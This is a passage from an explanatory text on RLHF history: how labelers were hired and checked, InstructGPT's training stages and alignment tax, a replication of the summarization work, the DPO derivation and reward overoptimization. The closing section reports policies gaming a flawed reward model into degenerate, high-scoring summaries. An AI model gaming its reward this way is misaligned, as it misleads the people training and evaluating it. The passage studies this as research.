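The researchers also did much more of the management themselves. They made many comparisons, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The new instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Because concision came fifth, labelers who favored longer summaries may partly have been following the instructions.

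Labelers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices, and paid them by the hour.

For each comparison, labelers wrote down what they understood from the summaries before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. It probably also made the 2019 shortcut of looking for copied sentences harder, because labelers didn't yet have the post. They then read the post and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

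Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers also answered some questions themselves. They ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed difficult cases by video call. They dismissed the weakest labelers and kept good ones for the whole project.

Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the Reddit users' own, to detect drift in the labelers' standards. If labelers began to favor one source more than before, their standards had probably changed. Their preference stayed roughly constant, but this check would not detect a bias they had from the beginning.

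On the comparisons that researchers had labeled most often, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the labelers' rate wasn't clearly higher. The result suggests that the 2019 gap had closed, at least on these comparisons, which were all between summaries from one supervised model. Over the whole reward model training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated labeler-researcher agreement at 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

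### What an agreement rate measures

Even careful labelers sometimes disagreed. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worried that she would cry while trying on dresses, because her mother had left when she was 14, and that her crying would offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, but it also covered her trouble with the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second.

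A simple model helps in interpreting the overall rates. Suppose one summary in every pair really is better, and each labeler picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Labelers in the 2020 training data agreed with each other 72% of the time. They would agree this often if each picked the better summary 83% of the time ($p$ = 0.83) or only 17% of the time ($p$ = 0.17). Agreement measures how consistently labelers apply a standard, even if that standard is wrong.

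Comparing labelers with researchers helps only if the researchers' answers are a suitable standard. For the Reddit summaries they were, more or less by definition, because Stiennon and colleagues wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this arrangement "extension" because labelers extend the designers' judgments to new cases. Under extension, it makes sense to check labelers' answers against the designers' own. Agreement between labelers is a reasonable check when they provide evidence about facts. Coyne argues that neither check suits labelers who are meant to represent a population with differing views, because the data should also capture their disagreement.

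### More votes or more comparisons

Asking three people about the same comparison and taking the majority answer raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The 73% agreement between researchers implies that each of them is right about 84% of the time, so even a labeler who was always right would agree with a researcher only 84% of the time. If each labeler is right 83% of the time and everyone makes mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher 79% of the time. The real gain was probably smaller because labelers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult comparisons.

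Despite this gain, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. With three labels each, the same amount of work would have covered a third as many. They found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so cutting the data to a third would lower accuracy by roughly 1.7 points. Cleaner labels might have offset some or all of that loss.

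Removing doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse. Labels that workers had marked as low-confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding workers with poor agreement rates didn't help either.

This makes sense if most of the errors were random. Suppose careful labelers would choose summary A over B 80% of the time, and one label in six is reversed by accident. A still gets about 70% of the labels, so the reward model still ranks A above B, but with a smaller gap between their scores. A bias that labelers share does not average out, so more labels from the 2019 workforce would only have trained the reward model to favor copying more reliably.

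### InstructGPT's screening test

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with people who worked on the task full-time. As in the 2020 summarization experiments, they trained labelers at the start, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They usually had only one person label each comparison, citing cost.

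Customers' prompts sometimes touched on controversial or sensitive subjects, so the researchers added a screening test. They marked the sensitive items in a set of prompts and responses, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate flagged the same items. They also compared candidates' rankings of responses with their own, and gave candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts a score out of 7.

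Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content across many areas, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group.

The InstructGPT researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice of labelers was subjective. The 75% cutoff was fairly high, since the 2020 researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time about summaries, although the tasks were different.

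### Labelers who had not trained the model

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors. These held-out labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups may have judged outputs of different difficulty, which had greatly affected agreement in the 2020 summarization experiments. The figures don't suggest that screening made labelers more consistent with one another.

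The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. In another test, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on every combination of four. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which training labelers agreed with each other.

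These results are decent evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of about 40 labelers. They are weaker evidence about people unlike those labelers, because all five groups came from the same screened team and the held-out labelers came from the same vendors.

### Who the labelers were

Each project ran a voluntary, anonymous survey of its labelers. The 2020 paper thanks 36 contractors by name, and 21 people answered its survey. For InstructGPT, 19 of about 40 labelers answered.

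| | Summarization, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 61.9% | 44.4% |
| White | 42.9% | 31.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 23.8% | 52.6% |
| American nationality | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino nationality | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi nationality | None listed | 22% |
| Largest age group | 20–29 (42.9%) | 25–34 (47.4%) |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | 85% | 89% |

The InstructGPT labelers surveyed included fewer Americans and more people from Asia than those surveyed for the summarization experiments. Most respondents in both surveys were young and had university degrees. Each survey was so small that one respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points, and neither shows how many labels each person contributed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers, who were mainly English speakers, did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

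Nineteen of InstructGPT's labelers also answered a survey about the job. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, six found the work repetitive, and all 19 were glad they had done it. These answers are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the survey itself and about half the team didn't respond. The answers about pay are opinions and include no wage figures.

### Researchers' labels as the standard

Stiennon and colleagues had judged their labelers against researchers' labels, but they warned against doing the same on harder tasks. They thought it was probably wrong to treat researchers' labels as the "gold standard" where people might disagree about how a model should behave. They recommended that people from the groups a model affects help define good behavior and work as labelers.

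InstructGPT's screening test used researchers' labels as the standard, even for identifying sensitive content, where people from different backgrounds often disagree. A candidate who recognized an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it. The question about cultural groups, by contrast, was a way to find people who knew things the researchers didn't.

Coyne sees a minor inconsistency in what the project wanted from labelers. It mostly asked them to reproduce its designers' preferences, but some of its tests checked for independent knowledge of sensitive speech. Coyne also points out that an instruction to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves labelers unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or the community's.

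Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the preferences of the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases, and the customers who had written the prompts. Most of those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers said they were not claiming that these were the right people to consult.

The InstructGPT paper also suggested having several people label each example to find disagreements, and giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. Neither is possible with one label per comparison. Using a single label had been a sensible way to save money on Reddit summaries, where disagreement was largely noise. On a political or moral question, it can hide a 60–40 split among labelers that may reflect real differences in what people think.

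The overall agreement rates are little help in judging how serious this was, because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. Labelers could have disagreed far more on those prompts than on the rest without changing the average much.

### Different priorities in training and evaluation

The researchers told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "this is what we really care about". The researchers had therefore chosen to train on a standard different from their own, whereas in 2019 the labelers' standard had differed from the researchers' without anyone noticing.

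OpenAI's researchers told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when labeling training data. Putting harmlessness first would have required deciding what the model should refuse, and that depends on how it is used. Toxic text is harmful in a customer's chatbot but can be useful for training a system to detect toxicity. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse might reject innocent requests.

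InstructGPT follows most instructions even when the result could cause harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

If anything, the change in priorities should have counted against InstructGPT in the final evaluations, but labelers still preferred its largest version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Most requests involve no conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so this result mainly shows that InstructGPT was better at ordinary tasks.

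Smaller details of the instructions probably affected the model too. The researchers told labelers to reward humility about what can be known, and suspected that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

The wording of questions also mattered. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggle to choose the best summary when every option has a different fault, and suggested asking narrower questions, such as what is wrong with a summary. Ouyang and colleagues also moved to narrower questions about harm. They first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone would use it. They then asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the output contained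 violent content or denigrated a protected group. But labelers still ranked the outputs by overall quality, and the researchers trained the reward model on those rankings.

### Later annotation projects

The AI company Anthropic chose labelers for its 2022 assistant by the quality of their writing rather than their agreement rate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how it recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and others through Upwork. The researchers let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They looked at conversations written by about 20 workers, who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and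 hoped that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

Anthropic's workers talked with the model and chose between two responses at each turn, so they were judging answers to their own requests. InstructGPT's labelers had to infer from a written prompt what an unknown customer wanted.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, which they considered poor compared with OpenAI's results. The reward model still chose the better response 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which another group had reported an average human score of 75%. As with the Reddit summaries, much of the noise in individual labels had apparently averaged out.

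In its three most confident mistakes on that test, the reward model preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. Anthropic had told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often chose responses with broken links. People who don't check facts tend to make the same mistakes, so collecting more of their labels would not have corrected these errors.

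Anthropic's workforce also changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved. That made it harder to tell how much regularly updating the models with new data had helped. A standing comparison like the one OpenAI used in 2020 could have given them some idea of how far the workers' standards had shifted.

Pay affected both quality and speed. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, who earned money per task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. With per-task pay, a slow model reduces a worker's hourly earnings. Anthropic had invited its regular workers to a chat channel and asked them to report such problems. When they reported that one type of model was slower, Anthropic raised the pay for using it.

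Such direct contact is harder when a vendor manages the workforce. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgments about the safety and helpfulness of AI responses, researchers hired 70 full-time workers through the labeling company AIJet Data and did not deal with them directly. The researchers and workers disagreed about what made a response harmless, specifically how harmful an incorrect answer was and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as marijuana legalization and gun control. The researchers concluded that their criteria had been too simple and revised them, after which agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

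*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a similar arrangement, with a quality-control team at the vendor between the workers and the researchers. The project required a set level of agreement but did not aim for 100%, because that would have been unrealistic and too expensive. The researchers also thought that demanding perfect agreement could add their own biases to the data. The 2020 paper gives a similar warning, though the *Safe RLHF* researchers' judgment was still part of the quality check.

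Workers on the project judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Some found the distinction difficult, so the researchers wrote guides to it. Separate judgments let developers decide later how to balance the two, which a single overall ranking does not allow.

Coyne recommends dividing the task in this way and then deciding whose judgment should count for each part. Agreement among knowledgeable people is useful for judging whether an answer contains a factual error, but on how an assistant should discuss gun control, a higher agreement rate may only mean that workers have learned the researchers' answer. Developers also have to decide whose judgment should count when AI models make the comparisons instead of labelers, because someone still has to choose the principles the models apply.

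## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the method

An ablation tests what a part of a training method contributes by removing or replacing it, training again and comparing the results. In one ablation, Stiennon and colleagues compared separate policy and value networks with a single shared network. The separate networks earned more reward but needed more memory. The comparison didn't measure labelers' preferences, so it doesn't show how much better the summaries became.

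Neither project tested many of the other inherited parts as directly. Most of the evidence about them comes from comparisons of InstructGPT at different stages of training, an outside replication of the summarization results, and newer algorithms that leave parts out.

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to compare models from each stage on the held-out customer prompts. Plain GPT-3 did worst. Adding a well-chosen passage to its prompt helped, training on demonstrations helped more, and PPO helped most. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to labelers' preferences.

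Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the added passage 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. In the summarization experiments, training on human feedback had made up for a tenfold difference in size.

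The 73% figure is the closest measure of what rankings and reinforcement learning added, although PPO started from a slightly different supervised model. These rates are too coarse to show how much each step helped. InstructGPT led prompted GPT-3 by about as much as it led the SFT model, even though the SFT model ranked above prompted GPT-3 overall.

These prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

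Another test kept imitation training but replaced the demonstrations with FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. The versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on these collections learned from about 1 million examples each, compared with about 13,000 demonstrations for the SFT model. Labelers chose the FLAN version over the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 version 27%. This change in data reduced labelers' preference for the model about as much as leaving out reinforcement learning did. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets are weighted toward tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

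On closed-domain tasks, where the response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%). That comparison alone can't show whether the demonstrations or PPO caused the improvement, because InstructGPT was trained with both.

Results on TruthfulQA do separate the stages. This public test has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Specially trained models judged the answers of the 175-billion-parameter models:

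| Answers judged | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| Truthful and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

Training on demonstrations made answers truthful more often, but nearly half of the SFT model's truthful answers gave no useful information. After PPO, almost all the truthful answers were informative too. But the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the PPO model was truthful 94% of the time but both truthful and informative only 59% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement over GPT-3 in human evaluations as small but significant, though the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

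Reinforcement learning did little to reduce toxicity. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, the average automatic toxicity score was 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 for the SFT model and 0.196 for PPO-ptx. Without that request, PPO-ptx scored about the same as GPT-3.

### The alignment tax and two remedies

PPO made the model better at customers' requests but worse at several standard tests. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers.

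| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

With examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, PPO-ptx beat GPT-3. The exception was DROP without examples, where PPO-ptx regained only 2 of the 14 points lost. The SFT model had already lost about 12 of those points, so imitating demonstrations evidently lowered the score on its own.

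The summarization method already included a KL penalty meant to limit how far training changes a model, so the natural remedy was to strengthen it. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the pretraining text and using the original GPT-3 as the reference. They raised the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. The reward dropped significantly, but the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. When they included pretraining text with a coefficient $\gamma$ of at least 20, both scores recovered with little loss of reward. The exact value of $\gamma$ hardly affected labelers' ratings.

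This result makes sense because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. The same was true in 2020, but the researchers wanted a model that summarized well and judged it only on summaries, so getting worse at translating French would not have affected their results. A general assistant needs to keep many more of GPT-3's abilities.

The pretraining text supplemented the KL penalty but could not replace it. Even with the text mixed in, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 and at 2. Mixing in the text also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, but it did not keep benchmark scores from falling indefinitely. When the researchers doubled the length of training for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

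Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviewed later measurements and concluded that the alignment tax has shrunk with scale within the model families studied. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, for example, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability after RLHF, while models with 13 and 52 billion scored higher on tests with no examples in the prompt. Canale also cites evidence that the tax behaves like forgetting and that averaging model weights reduces it.

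InstructGPT's scores don't fit that trend. On SQuAD with examples, plain PPO lowered the score by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and translation, with or without examples. Size may not be the cause, since the researchers were able to try only two learning rates for that model. With pretraining text mixed in, the losses on the tests with examples show no clear trend.

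A model can appear to have a small alignment tax simply because training changed it little, so a fair comparison across model sizes would hold the benefit of training constant. Canale therefore proposes measuring how much ability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. His experiments, on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, instead measured how much training was needed to reach such a target. For correcting false answers, that amount hardly changed with model size.

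### Repeating the summarization experiment

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the whole procedure on OpenAI's Reddit data. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size four times with different random seeds. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. GPT-3.5 replaced human evaluators.

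The main pattern was the same. As the reward models got larger, their average accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose from 63% to 67% to 69%, close to the 72% rate at which OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the Reddit users' own nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI's 70% came from a different judge, so the two figures aren't comparable. The policies again wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, but they also won at every length the researchers compared.

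The reproduction by Huang and colleagues differed from the original in its PPO data. They had to guess which posts OpenAI had used, and they reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training about 8.6 times each. The original project had a larger set of posts for this step and used each one fewer than four times. The results were still similar, which suggests that the method tolerates this kind of difference.

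Several of the details Huang and colleagues describe concern how a summary ends. A language model marks the end of a text with a special token. Many programs also use this token as filler to bring short examples up to a common length, then exclude all filler from training, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a different token as filler, and their policies learned to finish their summaries.

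The end token also matters for the reward model, because training makes only the score at that position meaningful. Scores at earlier positions were almost always negative, regardless of the summary's quality. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end token therefore has no valid score. The researchers gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, as they suspected OpenAI had done. This also encouraged the policy to be concise.

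They also turned off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same summary would get a different probability each time, which would make both the KL penalty and PPO's limit on updates unreliable.

The paper lists 25 such details, but for most of them the researchers explain why they matter without reporting a run that leaves them out. They did compare runs with and without one of the details, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. With whitening, policies wrote shorter summaries and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. There was little difference between summaries of equal length, so whitening had mainly changed how much the policy wrote.

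Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned more penalized reward than the other runs, so PPO had optimized the reward successfully. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some consisted of long strings of words without spaces. The reward model was probably the cause. At this size, the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. The policy was also smaller in these runs, so the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of the reward model.

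Huang and colleagues also checked how often their trained models chose the token that the original Pythia model would have ranked first. Most tokens matched, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end of a summary. The researchers took this as a sign that the ability to summarize came largely from pretraining. OpenAI had similarly described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

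### The best policy under a KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues had stated which policy maximizes the penalized reward. The derivation is short, and it leads directly to a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. For a single prompt, the average penalized reward of a policy $\pi$ is:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

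The right-hand side simply moves the reward inside the logarithm, using $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$. It resembles a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a proper set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

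The average penalized reward then equals:

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the second answer's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^{2} = 0.74$, while the first keeps its 0.9. The second answer's share is $0.74/(0.9 + 0.74)$, or 45%. Other values of $\beta$ give:

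| β | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Best probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | More than 99.99% |

The formula also shows what can happen when labelers disagree. If 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B, a well-fitted reward model scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy gives A 60% and B 40%, the same as the labelers' split. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, it gives A practically 100%. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it still pushes the policy toward always giving the majority's answer. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, describe the case with no penalty, where the best policy always gives the highest-scoring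 response.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same formula in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal what that reward must have been:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would be a problem because it means summing over every possible response. But the pairwise loss uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, the probability of the second answer rose from 0.1 to 0.451 and that of the first fell from 0.9 to 0.549. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.51 and −0.49, and multiplying their difference by $\beta$ gives 1, the original gap in reward.

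Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO keeps the supervised starting point, the human comparisons, the pairwise loss and the reference policy. It drops the separate reward model, the value network and PPO, and the policy no longer has to generate text during training. It needs two models instead of four.

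The derivation assumes that training reaches the best policy exactly and that the comparisons determine the reward. Huang and colleagues tested how well the derivation holds on the Reddit data. They trained DPO policies on the same comparisons as their reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate, and checked how often each policy's implied reward picked the summary that labelers had preferred. The implied reward was less accurate than the separate reward model at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

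They suggested several reasons. A reward model can change a score by adjusting its final layer, but DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. DPO's loss also covers every token, while the reward model's applies only at the end. The shared settings may have suited reward models better, and the accuracy of DPO's implied reward doesn't measure the quality of the summaries its policy writes, so this result doesn't show how well DPO works overall.

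As a side effect, DPO's implied rewards generally fell for both preferred and rejected summaries. A negative implied reward means that the policy is less likely than the SFT model to produce that summary, even if labelers preferred it. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two summaries' implied rewards. The probability that both summaries lose must go to other text, which labelers may never have compared.

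In one example from the replication, a Reddit user got back at his mother for her loud morning television by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat, with enough bass to shake the walls. The smallest PPO policy wrote that the mother's noise had shaken the walls, and the smallest DPO policy wrote that she had been annoyed by the song on television. Both summaries are wrong, but the largest reward model scored the PPO summary at 1.33, almost the same as the user's own accurate summary, and the DPO summary at −0.68. A comparison of the algorithms by reward score would strongly favor PPO here, although its summary is no more accurate.

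### Fixed comparisons and fresh responses

PPO trains on responses the policy has just generated, while DPO trains on a fixed set. Raheja and Pochhi think this is perhaps the most consequential choice among these methods. If labelers never compared a certain kind of response, DPO gets no direct information about it and may make it more likely by accident. PPO will sample that response if it becomes likely, and the reward model will score it.

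The survey cites a theorem that, to be sure of finding the best policy, DPO needs data covering the responses of every candidate policy, while PPO needs data covering only those of the best one. According to the survey, this explains why PPO did better than DPO in experiments where the comparisons were not diverse. PPO's advantage depends on whether the reward model scores new responses correctly, and the failed 1-billion-parameter runs show what can happen when it doesn't.

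Raheja and Pochhi also argue that DPO overfits more easily, because its loss enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum. If labelers always prefer one response to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implied rewards grows, so it never indicates when training should stop. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces this loss with one that is lowest at a fixed gap.

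Other methods in the survey take out more of what InstructGPT inherited, or a different part of it:

| Method | What it removes | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Separate reward model, PPO | A loss on the policy's own probabilities |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | The same, and pairwise comparisons | Labels of "good" or "bad" for single responses |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | The same as DPO, and the reference policy | Average log-probability per token, with a target gap |
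| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | The same as DPO, the reference policy and the separate SFT stage | One loss for imitation and comparisons together |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | Value network | Scores relative to other responses to the same prompt |

Of the alternatives to PPO, GRPO is the most similar to it, because the policy still generates new responses and learns from their scores. GRPO estimates the expected score from a group of responses to the same prompt, so it has no value function. The 2020 ablation, which settled whether to give the value function its own network, therefore doesn't apply to GRPO.

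Some newer versions of DPO restore the repeated sampling that the original removed. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, people or models compare them, and DPO updates the policy on those comparisons before the next round. This is the cycle of sampling and comparing that Stiennon and colleagues described in 2020, with DPO in place of the reward model and PPO.

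## Theory and experiments on optimizing a reward model too far

As training moves a policy's outputs away from the kinds that labelers have compared, the reward model's score can keep rising even as people like the outputs less. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The 2020 summarization project measured the effect of optimizing a reward model too far using human judges. Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many judgments, so later experiments have mostly replaced people with a large reward model or another AI model.

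### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against one reward model, varying the KL coefficient β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

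This reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and came from the generation before the final one. By a count from the paper's appendix, it was trained on 47,145 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them included a summary written by a PPO policy, and that policy had a KL divergence of just 1.8 from the supervised model. The most distant summaries chosen with a reward model came from best-of-63 sampling, at a divergence of 3.2.

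Policies trained against this reward model soon went beyond that range. A coefficient of 0.10 led to a divergence of 3.8, 0.07 to 9.4 and 0.05 to 19, so halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold. The most extreme policy reached 250.

Stiennon and colleagues published some of that policy's summaries, which they described as long, low in quality and full of oddities, though still roughly on topic. The summary of a post about a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In nearly all the samples, someone "stubbornly" does something or puts it off despite a reasonable compromise, this is "negatively effecting" several parts of life, and the summary ends with swearing and a plea such as "pls halp". One post was about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge, and the policy got both the landlord and the fridge right.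 But when it summarized a post about a worker's replacement who watched Netflix all day, it wrote that an employee was putting off a replacement, and left out Netflix.

A known weakness of the reward models may explain the pleas for help. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships or relationship advice. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about 25% of the time. A policy trained against the smaller model could probably have raised its score by asking for help in every summary.

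The InstructGPT paper has no comparable curve. Its closest evidence is a test in which labelers rated models with β at about 0.01 and 0.02 highest and models with β at 0 and 2 poorly. That fits the 2020 pattern, since a policy can optimize the reward model too far with no penalty and barely changes with a very large one. But the InstructGPT researchers didn't publish these models' KL divergences, so nobody can plot the ratings on a curve like the 2020 one.

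### How far best-of-N sampling goes

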